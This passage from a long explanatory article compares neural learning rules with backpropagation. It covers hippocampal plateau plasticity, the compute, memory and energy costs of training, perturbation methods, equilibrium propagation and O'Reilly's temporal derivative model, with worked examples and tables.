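Looking ahead here means extrapolating from the present error and its slope. For a signal that rises and falls at a steady frequency, extrapolation gets the timing exactly right but makes the error signal too large, because it amplifies fast changes that the exact method would damp. For a neuron with a τ_m of 100 milliseconds and a τ_r of zero, the error signal is twice as large as it should be at 1.6 cycles per second and about 11 times as large at 5. Slow learning averages out much of this distortion, but Ellenberger and colleagues say learning is not guaranteed to reach a good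 solution when signals change quickly.

They tested the theory on two classification tasks. In MNIST-1D, a short pattern lies somewhere in a longer, noisy signal, and the network must identify which of ten patterns it is. Google Speech Commands contains 105,829 one-second recordings of spoken words. The network received each signal as a stream and updated its weights as the signal arrived, while the networks it was compared with were trained offline with backpropagation.

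| Network | MNIST-1D | Speech commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective errors, learning online | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Gated recurrent network | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 96.7% | 92.3% |
| Plain feedforward network | 65.5% | 88.0% |

It also predicted a chaotic time series about as well as a standard recurrent network. These are good results for a local rule, but the networks had no loops within their layers and no spikes. Their feedback weights were copies of the forward weights, although accuracy barely dropped when the two differed by less than 30°.

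Extrapolation also needs an error to extrapolate from. On MNIST-1D, the network received the correct answer as a target throughout each signal, so an error was always available. In the three-step example, there is no error until step 2, and by then the input has gone. The rule multiplies the present error by the present input, so w1 would never change. A larger network could retain the input in slow neurons, but an eligibility trace seems better suited to a reward that arrives without warning.

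According to EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, the group is now looking for signs of its model in brain data. The model's distinctive prediction is the pairing of forward and error cells with swapped time constants. Finding neurons that respond to the slope of their input would not be enough to support the model, since such neurons are useful for many things.

### Plateau potentials in the hippocampus

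The clearest case of a single event changing synapses that were active seconds earlier comes from the hippocampus. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes how Jeffrey Magee, Christine Grienberger and Katie Bittner were recording from the hippocampus of running rodents in 2014 when they noticed that a cell could become a place cell after a single plateau potential. A plateau potential is a large rise in the voltage of a neuron's dendrites that lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds. When the researchers triggered a plateau themselves, the cell began to fire at the spot where the animal had been.

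Ordinary Hebbian plasticity usually needs many pairings of spikes milliseconds apart. In brain slices, Bittner and colleagues (2017) paired input with plateau potentials only five times, and the synapses strengthened considerably even though the input was too weak to make the cell fire. Synapses could change if they were active seconds before or after the plateau, and the window was longer on one side than the other. When mice ran faster during the plateau, the resulting place field was wider, as expected if the window is fixed in time. Magee named the process behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

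Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity looks like a three-factor rule in which the plateau potential is the third factor. A plateau occurs in one neuron at a time, so unlike a wave of dopamine, it could in principle give each neuron its own teaching signal. But it doesn't seem to carry a positive or negative error. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that the same plateau can strengthen some synapses and weaken others. Weak synapses tend to strengthen and strong ones to weaken, so the direction of change depends on a synapse's current strength as well as on timing.

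It is also unclear how much information the timing of a plateau contains. In area CA1, the output region of the hippocampus, plateaus depend on input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, describes this input as a special training signal. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* instead treats the timing of plateaus as roughly random. Random plateaus could still store memories by assigning a few cells to each experience, but they would not correct errors.

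Researchers also haven't identified the molecule that marks the eligible synapses. Bellec and colleagues mention an activated form of the enzyme CaMKII as a possible trace. But Neuroscience News' *How Brains Learn Over Longer Timescales* reports that after this kind of plasticity, CaMKII becomes active unpredictably and over larger parts of the cell, which makes it a poor label for individual synapses.

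The process can also create responses to things other than places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* describes mice whose CA1 cells acquired lasting responses to odours after large, plateau-like calcium events, including some that the experimenters induced with light. But the process isn't universal, even within the hippocampus. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* found that plateaus rarely created new place fields in the neighbouring area CA3.

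### The same plasticity in neocortex

Two preprints from 2025 extend the finding to layer 5 of the mouse neocortex. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the neocortex* reports that plateaus are common in layer 5 cells of the primary visual cortex, and that a single plateau, spontaneous or induced, can lastingly change how a cell responds to images. In slices, pairing input with a plateau a few times changed specific synapses, even when the two were seconds apart.

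The other preprint, *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity*, studied a higher visual area while mice learned a task. When the experimenters introduced a new rewarded image, some cells abruptly changed which images they responded to most strongly. Inducing a plateau could change a cell's responses from one trial to the next, but a rapid train of ordinary spikes had no effect. Inhibiting the outer dendrites, where plateaus begin, slowed the change across the population. This is stronger evidence than a slice experiment because it connects the plateaus to changes during learning.

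However, in *Discovery and characterization of plateau potentials in cortical neurons of awake mice*, Mojica Soto-Albors also recorded plateaus in the primary visual cortex but found that pairing with them did not change the cells' spiking, unlike in CA1. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* still considers it an open question whether this plasticity operates beyond CA1.

If behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity does operate in the neocortex, its value for credit assignment depends on what triggers the plateaus. *Credit Assignment via Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, by Cone, Clopath and Costa, generalizes the rule and applies it to supervised learning, including in recurrent networks. In a simulation, though, the modeller can choose the teaching signal. O'Reilly notes that Magee's review, *Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026), leaves the source of that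 signal in layer 5 unclear. The outer dendrites of layer 5 cells receive extensive input from the thalamus, but nobody has shown that this input carries information about how a cell's activity affected an error.

O'Reilly suspects that plateaus train only the output stage. Layer 5 cells are the neocortex's main output neurons, and CA1 is the output region of the hippocampus, so a fast rule in these cells could learn to read out signals that the rest of the circuit has built up more slowly. In the two-synapse network, such a rule would adjust w2, the synapse next to the output, but would not solve the problem of training w1. O'Reilly's proposal for the slower learning relies on changes in activity between a prediction and its outcome, over about a fifth of a second.

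## What backpropagation costs in computation, memory and energy

Training a network with backpropagation takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it, however many weights it has. That is little arithmetic for an algorithm that computes a separate correction for every weight. Backpropagation also needs extra memory, because each layer's activity must stay available until the errors come back, and it delays learning, because no layer can learn before then.

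### Three passes' worth of arithmetic

The forward pass takes one multiplication per weight. Sending the errors back takes a second, and multiplying an error signal by an activity to get the weight change takes a third. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore needs a million multiplications for each of these steps. *An Educated Guess* (2026) also puts the total at about three forward passes. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) proves that backpropagation never takes more than a fixed multiple of the forward pass's computation, a limit that real-time recurrent learning does not have.

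Measured times agree fairly well. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports that one layer of a language model with 22 billion weights took 7.7 milliseconds for the forward pass and 11.9 milliseconds for the backward pass. In the mid-sized statistical models of *ADELIA* (2026), the backward pass took 1.3 to 2.4 times as long as the forward pass.

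The amount of computation backpropagation needs is a poor reason to think the cortex could not use it. The cortex would need about as much feedback signalling as forward signalling, and it has plenty of feedback connections.

### Memory for past activity

As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the memory needed to store past activity grows with the number of steps in the computation.

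GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how large this memory can get. It has 175 billion weights in 96 layers and reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Korthikanti and colleagues derived a formula for the stored activity of such a model:

```
bytes per layer:   n × d × (34 + 5 a n / d)

n = 2,048 tokens     d = 12,288 numbers per token
a = 96 attention heads, which compare the tokens with one another

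one layer:         25.2 million × (34 + 80) = 2.9 GB
96 layers:         275 GB
```

That is for a single passage of text. The graphics processors that Korthikanti and colleagues used held 80 GB each.

Engineers can save most of this memory by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. For GPT-3, this cuts the stored activity to 4.8 GB, plus working space for the layer in progress. But it adds a forward pass, and Korthikanti and colleagues found that training took 30–40% longer. When they recomputed only the comparisons between tokens, they saved 70% of the memory with 2.7% more arithmetic.

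Activity is only part of the memory that training needs. According to *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026), a language model with 30 billion weights takes about 60 GB to run and 600 GB to train. The training figure assumes Adam, a popular method that keeps two running averages for every weight. Backpropagation doesn't require those averages, which would take 240 GB at 4 bytes each.

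Each neuron could keep a record of its own activity, so a brain would not need one large store. Each record would also be much shorter than that of a unit in GPT-3, which has to store its activity for all 2,048 tokens. If a neuron's activity changed every 10 milliseconds and errors took 200 milliseconds to return, the neuron would need to store about 20 values. An eligibility trace could replace these with a single fading value, though it would blur their timing.

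### Waiting for the error

In backpropagation, a layer can't change its weights until the signal has reached the output and the error has come back. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) uses the term update locking for the wait while the later layers process the signal, and backwards locking for the full wait until the error returns. In a large model spread over many processors, most processors would sit idle during this wait. Engineers keep them busy by feeding in new data before the errors from the old data return. This takes more memory, because the first processor must store activity for as many small batches as there are processors in the chain. A brain would face the same tradeoff, since it can't stop seeing and hearing while it waits for an error.

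Synthetic gradients let each layer learn without waiting for its error signal. A small extra network predicts that signal from the layer's activity, and the layer learns from the prediction at once. The extra network later adjusts its predictions to match a better estimate from higher layers.

In the two-synapse network, the hidden unit's true error signal is w2 × (w2 × activity − 2), which is 4 × activity − 4 when w2 is 2. A predictor that had learned this formula would give the correct value, −2, at the current activity of 0.5. After one step of learning, the activity is 0.7 and w2 is 2.05, so the true value is −1.16 but the predictor gives −1.2. The predictor therefore has to keep learning as w2 changes. It would also need the target as an input if the target varied from one example to the next.

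*Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* (2017) found that networks trained with predicted gradients performed like those trained with backpropagation, although they distributed computation differently across their layers. A predictor near each group of neurons is an attractive idea for the cortex because it would tolerate slow feedback. But the predictor must learn from real errors, so the cortex would still need a feedback pathway.

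### Changing weights at random

Perturbation seems to avoid all these requirements. Every synapse changes slightly at random, and the network measures the resulting change in its error. If the error falls, each synapse moves further in the direction of its random change, and if the error rises, it moves the other way.

```
trial:           add a random change ξ, of typical size σ, to every weight
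measurement:     ΔE = E(w + ξ) − E(w)
weight change:   Δw = −η ΔE ξ / σ²
```

In weight perturbation, each synapse only has to store its own random change and receive one number that is the same for the whole network. The network doesn't have to send errors back or compute derivatives.

The problem is that all the weights change at once, so each synapse also gets credit for what the others did. Two trials in the two-synapse network show this, with changes of 0.01:

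| Change to w1 | Change to w2 | Change in error | Estimate for w1 | Estimate for w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.0248 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0148 | 1.48 | −1.48 |
| Average of the two | | | 1.98 | 0.50 |
| Backpropagation | | | 2 | 0.5 |

The average is nearly perfect, but the second trial alone would have moved w2 the wrong way, because each estimate of w2's slope is the true value of 0.5 plus or minus the much larger slope of w1.

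With N weights, the other N − 1 slopes add to each estimate with random signs, and their sum is typically about √N times the size of one slope. Averaging over P trials divides this noise by √P, so P has to be about as large as N:

```
cosine of the angle to the true gradient  ≈  √( P / (P + N) )
```

Estimating a gradient from trials to within 18° of the true gradient (a cosine of 0.95) takes about nine trials per weight. A network with a million weights would need about nine million trials for one estimate this accurate, while backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass.

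Node perturbation makes fewer random changes because it varies each neuron's input instead of each weight. Each synapse then multiplies its neuron's random change by the activity arriving at the synapse. Cortical neurons have thousands of synapses each, so this could cut the number of trials by a factor of thousands. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the number of trials needed for an accurate gradient grew with the number of weights under weight perturbation, and with the square root of the number of weights under node perturbation.

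But they also found that a network doesn't need an accurate gradient to learn. They trained networks on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and changed the weights after every trial. The number of trials needed to reach 80% accuracy varied less than tenfold across a thousandfold range of network sizes. One network with about 255,000 weights eventually matched backpropagation's accuracy of 91.6%. In a network with a million weights, node perturbation reached 80% only about twice as fast as weight perturbation.

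These results undercut the simple argument that perturbation must fail in any large network. But the task was easy, and the time needed rose sharply with the number of kinds of clothing to tell apart. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) gives a better idea of how much training perturbation needs. After ten passes through the handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer scored 90.2% with weight perturbation and 97.4% with backpropagation. Perturbation eventually reached about 97%, after about 30,000 passes, or 1.8 billion images. A person seeing five images per second without a break would need more than 11 years to see that many. A network with five hidden layers did worse and sometimes became unstable.

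Perturbation can fail completely on a harder task. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to train a language model with 355 million weights from scratch, estimating the gradient from one random direction per step. The cosine between each estimate and the true gradient was about 0.00004. The loss stalled near 8.5, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 4,900 equally likely tokens. With backpropagation, the loss fell below 3, equivalent to about 20 tokens.

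### Evolution strategies and forward gradients

Evolution strategies score many randomly altered copies of a network in parallel, then average the alterations, giving more weight to those that scored better. Because they use only the scores, they can train units that have no useful derivative.

The silent spiking unit from earlier has a threshold of 1 and a w1 of 0.5. If the copies' values of w1 vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, about one copy in 44 fires, and its error falls from 2 to 0. The average then moves w1 upward. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, practically no copy fires and the network learns nothing.

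In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made it practical to train with very large populations of model copies. Normally each copy needs its own table of random weight changes for every layer. They built each table by multiplying one random column by one random row, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. All copies can then share most of the arithmetic. For models with a billion weights, this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. The sum of many such tables can still change the weights in any direction.

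Evolution strategies have trained a small language model from scratch without derivatives, using whole-number weights and populations of up to 1,048,576. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The Transformer was also trained with plain gradient descent, and Adam usually trains such models much better. Both scores are poor, since large language models need less than 1 bit per byte.

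In this experiment, a population of two did much worse than larger ones. The size of the random changes matters too. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average update approaches the true gradient if the change to each weight shrinks faster than 1/√N as the number of weights, N, grows. Changes of typical size σ to N weights add up to a total distance of about σ√N, and the altered copies must stay close enough to the original network for the error to change roughly linearly. But if the units have thresholds, the changes must also be large enough to switch some of them on or off.

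Refining a trained model takes far fewer copies. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports improving language models with 7 billion weights using only 30 randomly changed copies per update. For most of the training, all 30 copies were worse than the original, yet their weighted average was better. With so many weights, random changes all have nearly the same length and so do about the same damage. Comparing the copies with one another cancels that shared damage and leaves the differences due to the direction of each change.

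Their formulas imply that the useless part of each update is still about 15,000 times longer than the useful part. The method can therefore work only if most random movement does little harm, which is more likely in a model that has already learned its main abilities. Factors other than the number of weights also matter. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with half a billion weights got worse with populations of 8 or 16 and needed at least 32, while models three and six times larger did nearly as well with 16 as with 64. All of these models first learned their abilities through backpropagation, so they are weak evidence that a brain could build such abilities by perturbation.

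*Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) introduced a way to train networks with forward gradients, which replace the measured change in error with an exact rate of change. Along with each activity, the forward pass computes how fast that activity would change if the weights moved in a chosen random direction. For the direction (1, −1) in the two-synapse network, the error falls at a rate of 1.5, so the estimates are 1.5 for w1 and −1.5 for w2. This removes the inaccuracy of taking a finite step, but the estimate for w2 is as wrong as before. Forward gradients also need the slope of every unit, so unlike evolution strategies they can't train units with a hard threshold.

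*Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) reports that forward-mode methods use the same amount of memory however long the computation runs, while the memory ordinary backpropagation uses grows in proportion to the computation's length. Forward-mode methods need more training steps, though, and make most sense for long computations whose individual steps are too simple for recomputation to save memory.

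### Settling on graphics processors and other hardware

Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and other methods that rely on settling are slow on graphics processors, which have to simulate the settling step by step. Qi and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on the same kind of hardware:

| Network | Settling steps | Backpropagation (seconds) | Predictive coding (seconds) | Ratio |
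|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| VGG-7 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| VGG-10 | 10 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| VGG-15 | 15 | 9.4 | 79.6 | 8.5 |

These ratios roughly match an estimate from counting operations. Each settling step sends predictions one way and errors the other, which takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so 15 steps should take roughly ten times as much as backpropagation. Fewer steps would narrow the gap, and *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) reports efficiency comparable to backpropagation when the activities start from better values.

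The comparison also depends on the hardware. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's processors work best on large, dense blocks of arithmetic, which suits backpropagation, and handle scattered local updates poorly. Dedicated circuits could reverse this advantage. Ikemoto (2026) writes in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* that a chip that runs backpropagation needs a separate path for errors, memory it can read by row and by column, and strict timing between the two passes. In an analog circuit, voltages settle by themselves, whereas a graphics processor has to simulate that process.

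Estimates of how much faster such chips would be still come mostly from calculation. In *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation*, Oh (2026) designed a digital chip with one small processor per neuron. For layers of n neurons, each update takes a number of clock cycles proportional to n, instead of the n² that a single processor would need. But graphics processors handle many connections at once, and backpropagation would also run faster if every neuron had its own processor. Oh tested learning only in software, on five small problems.

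Perturbation may gain the most from special hardware, because its trials are simple but numerous. Oripov and colleagues calculate that an analog chip running a million trials per second would finish a billion in about 16 minutes. A brain that needed a fifth of a second per trial would take more than six years. The gain from hardware is also a forecast here, because the perturbation chips of the 1990s had only about ten weights.

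### The energy of brains and of AI training

Marcus Raichle and Debra Gusnard noted in 2002 that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which is roughly 20 watts. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours, on processors that draw up to 700 watts each.

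| | Energy (megawatt-hours) | Years at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, birth to age 20 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Training GPT-3 | 1,287 | 7,300 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | up to 21,600 | 123,000 |

Backpropagation can directly explain only a small part of this gap, because the forward pass accounts for about a third of the arithmetic in training. If GPT-3 had learned from the same text through some other rule that used no energy, running the forward passes would still have taken about 430 megawatt-hours, enough to power a brain for 2,400 years.

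Much of the rest comes from the hardware. A graphics processor keeps moving weights and activities between its memory and its arithmetic units, as Oh notes, while a synapse stores its strength where it acts. Most cortical neurons are also silent most of the time, and silent neurons use little energy for signalling. GPT-3 was also trained on about 300 billion tokens, far more than the number of words anyone hears while growing up. A learning rule that needed fewer examples would save a lot of energy, so the rule may still affect energy use indirectly.

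A fair test would train the same network on the same data and chip, changing only the learning rule. Backpropagation would probably be faster on graphics processors, since predictive coding took more than eight times as long in the deepest network Qi and colleagues timed.

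## Learning from the difference between two states of activity

Suppose a cortical neuron fires at 20 spikes per second while an animal predicts what will happen next, and at 23 once feedback about the actual result reaches the neuron. The increase of 3 could serve as the neuron's error signal. This signal can be negative even though a firing rate can't, because rates can fall as well as rise. It also doesn't require a second set of cells. In most of the feedback models described so far, by contrast, the error doesn't change the neuron's activity.

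Lillicrap and colleagues call this hypothesis NGRAD, short for neural gradient representation by activity differences. Feedback moves each neuron toward an activity that would improve the output, and synapses then change so that the neuron gets closer to that activity without the feedback next time. Some NGRAD learning rules compare activity in two parts of the same cell, but the older ones compare activity at two moments.

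### From the Boltzmann machine to GeneRec

This family of methods began with the Boltzmann machine, which David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1985. Its units switch on and off at random, and each connection has the same strength in both directions. The network runs twice for every example, first with its output units fixed at the right answer and then with them free to change. Each weight increases according to how often the two units it connects are on together in the first run, and decreases according to how often they are on together in the second. Once the network behaves the same way in both runs, the two changes cancel and learning stops.

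Hinton and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Representations by Recirculation*, applied a similar idea to a loop of deterministic units. A group of visible units holds a pattern, passes activity to a hidden group and gets back a reconstruction of the pattern. The network then sends a blend of the original and the reconstruction around the loop. Each weight changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the difference between the receiving unit's activity on the two passes.

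This rule contains no term for the slope f′, because the change in a unit's activity already depends on the slope. If the slope is shallow, a small change in the unit's input hardly changes its activity. This helps with the remaining problem for spiking neurons, which was how a feedback pathway could scale each error by the neuron's responsiveness. If the change in activity is the error, an unresponsive neuron automatically passes on a small error.

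Recirculation follows the gradient if the visible units are linear, the weights are symmetric and the second pass differs only slightly from the first. Hinton and McClelland also tried it with random, asymmetric weights. A network with four visible and two hidden units learned to encode four patterns after an average of 48 weight updates. During learning, the weights in the two directions became roughly aligned. Forward weights aligned with feedback weights in a similar way in the later experiments with fixed random feedback.

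Recirculation only teaches a network to reproduce its input. O'Reilly (1996), in *Biologically Plausible Error-Driven Learning Using Local Activation Differences*, extended it to arbitrary pairs of inputs and outputs with an algorithm called GeneRec, for generalized recirculation. In the minus phase, the network receives only the input and settles on an answer. In the plus phase, the correct answer drives the output units, and connections running back from them change the hidden activity. For a sending activity x and a receiving activity y, the rules are:

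```
GeneRec:               Δw = η x⁻ (y⁺ − y⁻)
average both phases:   Δw = η ½(x⁻ + x⁺)(y⁺ − y⁻)
add the change for the
opposite direction:    ½(x⁻ + x⁺)(y⁺ − y⁻) + ½(y⁻ + y⁺)(x⁺ − x⁻)
                       = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻
```

The last line is contrastive Hebbian learning, which other researchers had derived from the Boltzmann machine. It strengthens a synapse when its two cells are active together after the answer arrives, and weakens it when they are active together before it arrives. O'Reilly instead derives the rule from backpropagation, so it approximates backpropagation while also keeping the weights in the two directions equal.

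The approximation can fail if the correct answer pushes the network into a different stable state. The difference in activity then reflects the jump between states as well as the error, and learning usually gets worse. In 2003 Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung proved that contrastive Hebbian learning matches backpropagation if the feedback is very weak. But if feedback is a hundredth as strong as the forward connections, the change in activity shrinks about a hundredfold with each layer back from the output, so earlier layers need far higher learning rates to compensate.

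### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation avoids the jump by pushing the output only slightly. Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, consider networks with an energy E, a number that depends on the activity of all the units and falls as the network settles:

```
free phase:      settle to a minimum of E
nudged phase:    settle to a nearby minimum of E + β × (error at the output)
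weight change:   Δw = −(η/β) × [ ∂E/∂w when nudged − ∂E/∂w when free ]
```

They proved that the weight changes approach those of gradient descent as β shrinks toward zero. The same units settle in the same way in both phases, so the network needs no separate machinery for a backward pass.

A suitable energy for the two-synapse network is E = ½(h − w1x)² + ½(y − w2h)², where h is the hidden activity. It behaves like two springs, one pulling h toward w1x and the other pulling the output y toward w2h. In the free phase both springs relax, with h = 0.5 and y = 1. The nudge adds a weak third spring that pulls y toward the target of 2. Since the spring between y and h pulls on both, the hidden activity rises too:

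```
free:      h = 0.5       y = 1
nudged:    h = 0.5190    y = 1.0476      (β = 0.01)

change to w1:   (h − w1x) × x / β = 0.0190 × 1 / 0.01        ≈ 1.90
change to w2:   (y − w2h) × h / β = 0.0095 × 0.5190 / 0.01   ≈ 0.49
```

There is nothing to subtract for the free phase, because both springs were relaxed. The exact values are 2 and 0.5, and a smaller nudge would bring the estimates closer to them. Averaging the results of a nudge toward the target and an equal nudge away from it helps even more:

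| How the output is pushed | Hidden activity | Change to w1 | Change to w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.833 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.633 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.519 | 1.90 | 0.49 |
| Average of β = 0.01 and β = −0.01 | | 2.005 | 0.499 |
| Output held at 2, no division | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Backpropagation | | 2 | 0.5 |

Holding the output at 2 still changes both weights in the right direction, though in the wrong proportion. The change to w1 also has the right sign when w2 is −2 and the target is 0. In that case, raising the output lowers the hidden activity, and w1 changes by −1.90.

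The first synapse gets this information because the spring between the two units acts in both directions with the same weight, w2. Standard equilibrium propagation therefore still needs symmetric connections, which Scellier and Bengio call a troubling issue from a biological perspective.

Scellier and Bengio's own experiments used a different energy, in which units joined by positive weights excite each other, as pyramidal cells do. The weight change is then the contrastive Hebbian change divided by β. The two-synapse network could not settle under this energy, because each pass around the loop would multiply the hidden unit's activity by four. They prevented such runaway activity by keeping each unit's value between 0 and 1.

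### Results and conditions

The first networks trained with equilibrium propagation had up to three hidden layers and misclassified 2–3% of handwritten digits. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2021) introduced averaging over opposite nudges, which reduced the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to 11.7%. *PotentialEP* (2026) applies equilibrium propagation to models that generate images of about the same size.

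The best result is the 10-layer ImageNet network of Kerjan and colleagues, which came within about one percentage point of backpropagation on top-five error. Its first guess was correct for 66.2% of the test images, compared with 67.7% for backpropagation. A version that nudged the network only once per image, randomly toward or away from the target, scored 65.3%. This version is easier to imagine in a brain because the synapses don't have to compare two nudged states.

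The ImageNet network has the same kind of energy as the two-synapse example, and its free phase takes only one forward pass. Networks with mutual excitation are harder to train. The best one in Kerjan and colleagues' comparison labelled 46% of images correctly on a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 pixels across. Kerjan and colleagues suspect that such networks are limited more by what they can compute than by equilibrium propagation itself. If so, the ImageNet score is good evidence that the learning rule works, but weaker evidence that a cortex with many mutually exciting cells could learn as well with it.

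The network must also settle. Scellier and Bengio's free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. If the units had a time constant of 10 milliseconds, those phases would last 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. The nudged phase was much shorter, at most 40 milliseconds on the same scale, because the activities only had to start moving in the right direction.

Researchers have relaxed the requirement for symmetry. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) gives two versions that compute exact gradients with asymmetric connections, one of which doubles the number of variables. But the exact gradient for the first synapse still depends on the forward weight w2, so information about that weight has to enter the second phase somehow.

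Living neurons would also have trouble with very small nudges because their firing is noisy. Kerjan and colleagues found that any β between 0.0002 and 0.1 worked about equally well in a smaller network, but the simulated units had no noise. Suppose an activity of 0.5 stands for 50 spikes per second and each phase lasts 100 milliseconds. A nudge of 0.01 then raises the hidden unit's expected count from 5 spikes to 5.19, while the difference between the two phases' counts varies randomly by about 3.2 spikes. Averaging over about 280 repetitions would reduce this noise to the size of the change. With β = 1, the change is about as large as the noise on a single trial, but the weight changes are less accurate.

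Synapses must also learn at the right time. After the nudge ends, the hidden activity falls from 0.519 back to 0.5, so a synapse that responded equally to every change in activity would undo what it had just learned. Scellier and Bengio therefore let synapses change in only one of the two phases, or in opposite directions in the two phases. *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) adds that a synapse must transfer the change to a lasting store, whether it learns at the end of the nudged phase or throughout it. In the brain, something would have to coordinate this timing across a great many synapses.

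### O'Reilly's temporal derivative model

O'Reilly has proposed a source for the two states and their timing. In his temporal derivative model, the neocortex continually predicts the next sensory input and then receives the actual input, which serves as the target, in a cycle of about 200 milliseconds. The temporal derivative is the change in a neuron's activity between the prediction and the outcome.

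The cycle depends on the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the areas at the back of the cortex. (The mediodorsal nucleus plays the same role for frontal cortex.) A pulvinar cell receives many synapses of ordinary strength from layer 6 of higher cortical areas and a few very strong ones, sometimes only one, from layer 5 cells in a lower area. Those layer 5 cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are silent between bursts.

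Between bursts, layer 6 drives the pulvinar, whose activity represents the higher areas' prediction. When a burst arrives, it replaces the prediction with the outcome, which is the lower area's actual signal. The pulvinar sends both states in turn to the higher areas, whose activity shifts when the outcome arrives. Connections between cortical areas then spread the shift to cells that don't receive the outcome directly, just as the nudge spread from y to h. The primary visual cortex can train the next visual area in this way.

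If the prediction was right, activity doesn't shift between the two states and no synapse should change. If it was wrong, the shift in each neuron's activity approximates that neuron's error signal. No cell has to subtract the prediction from the outcome, which is what error neurons do in predictive coding.

Each synapse still has to detect whether activity rose or fell. O'Reilly suggests that it does this through competition between two enzymes activated by the same calcium signal. CaMKII strengthens the synapse and DAPK1 weakens it. If CaMKII responds faster, it mostly reflects the outcome, while DAPK1 still reflects the prediction.

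A simple calculation illustrates the competition. Let the calcium signal be 1 for low activity and 2 for high, and let each enzyme keep a fading average of it, with time constants of 50 milliseconds for CaMKII and 150 for DAPK1. Both start at zero, and the weakening effect is a third stronger per unit. After 200 milliseconds:

| Activity, first half then second half | Strengthening | Weakening | Difference |
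|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high | 1.85 | 1.63 | +0.22 |
| High, low | 1.10 | 1.31 | −0.22 |
| Low, low | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| High, high | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |

The extra third is essential because, when activity starts from silence, even a constant rate is at first an increase, and the faster enzyme responds to it before the slower one. The weakening effect has to be just strong enough to cancel this lead by the end of the cycle. With these numbers, constant activity would strengthen the synapse if it lasted 100 milliseconds and weaken it if it lasted 400. Real enzymes are more complicated, but varying the duration would be a good test of any mechanism of this kind.

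### A test in slices of hippocampus

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested the predicted pattern in brain slices from mice 16 to 18 days old. They used area CA1 of the hippocampus, where O'Reilly's theory predicts the same kind of learning as in the neocortex. One electrode stimulated the incoming axons at 25 or 50 pulses per second while another injected a weak or strong current into the receiving cell. Each pattern lasted 200 milliseconds, and both the pulse rate and the current could change halfway through. The researchers repeated each pattern ten times, with 400-millisecond gaps, and measured the cell's response to a test pulse about half an hour later.

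| Input rate, first half then second half | Response afterward (before = 1) | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 per second | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 per second | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

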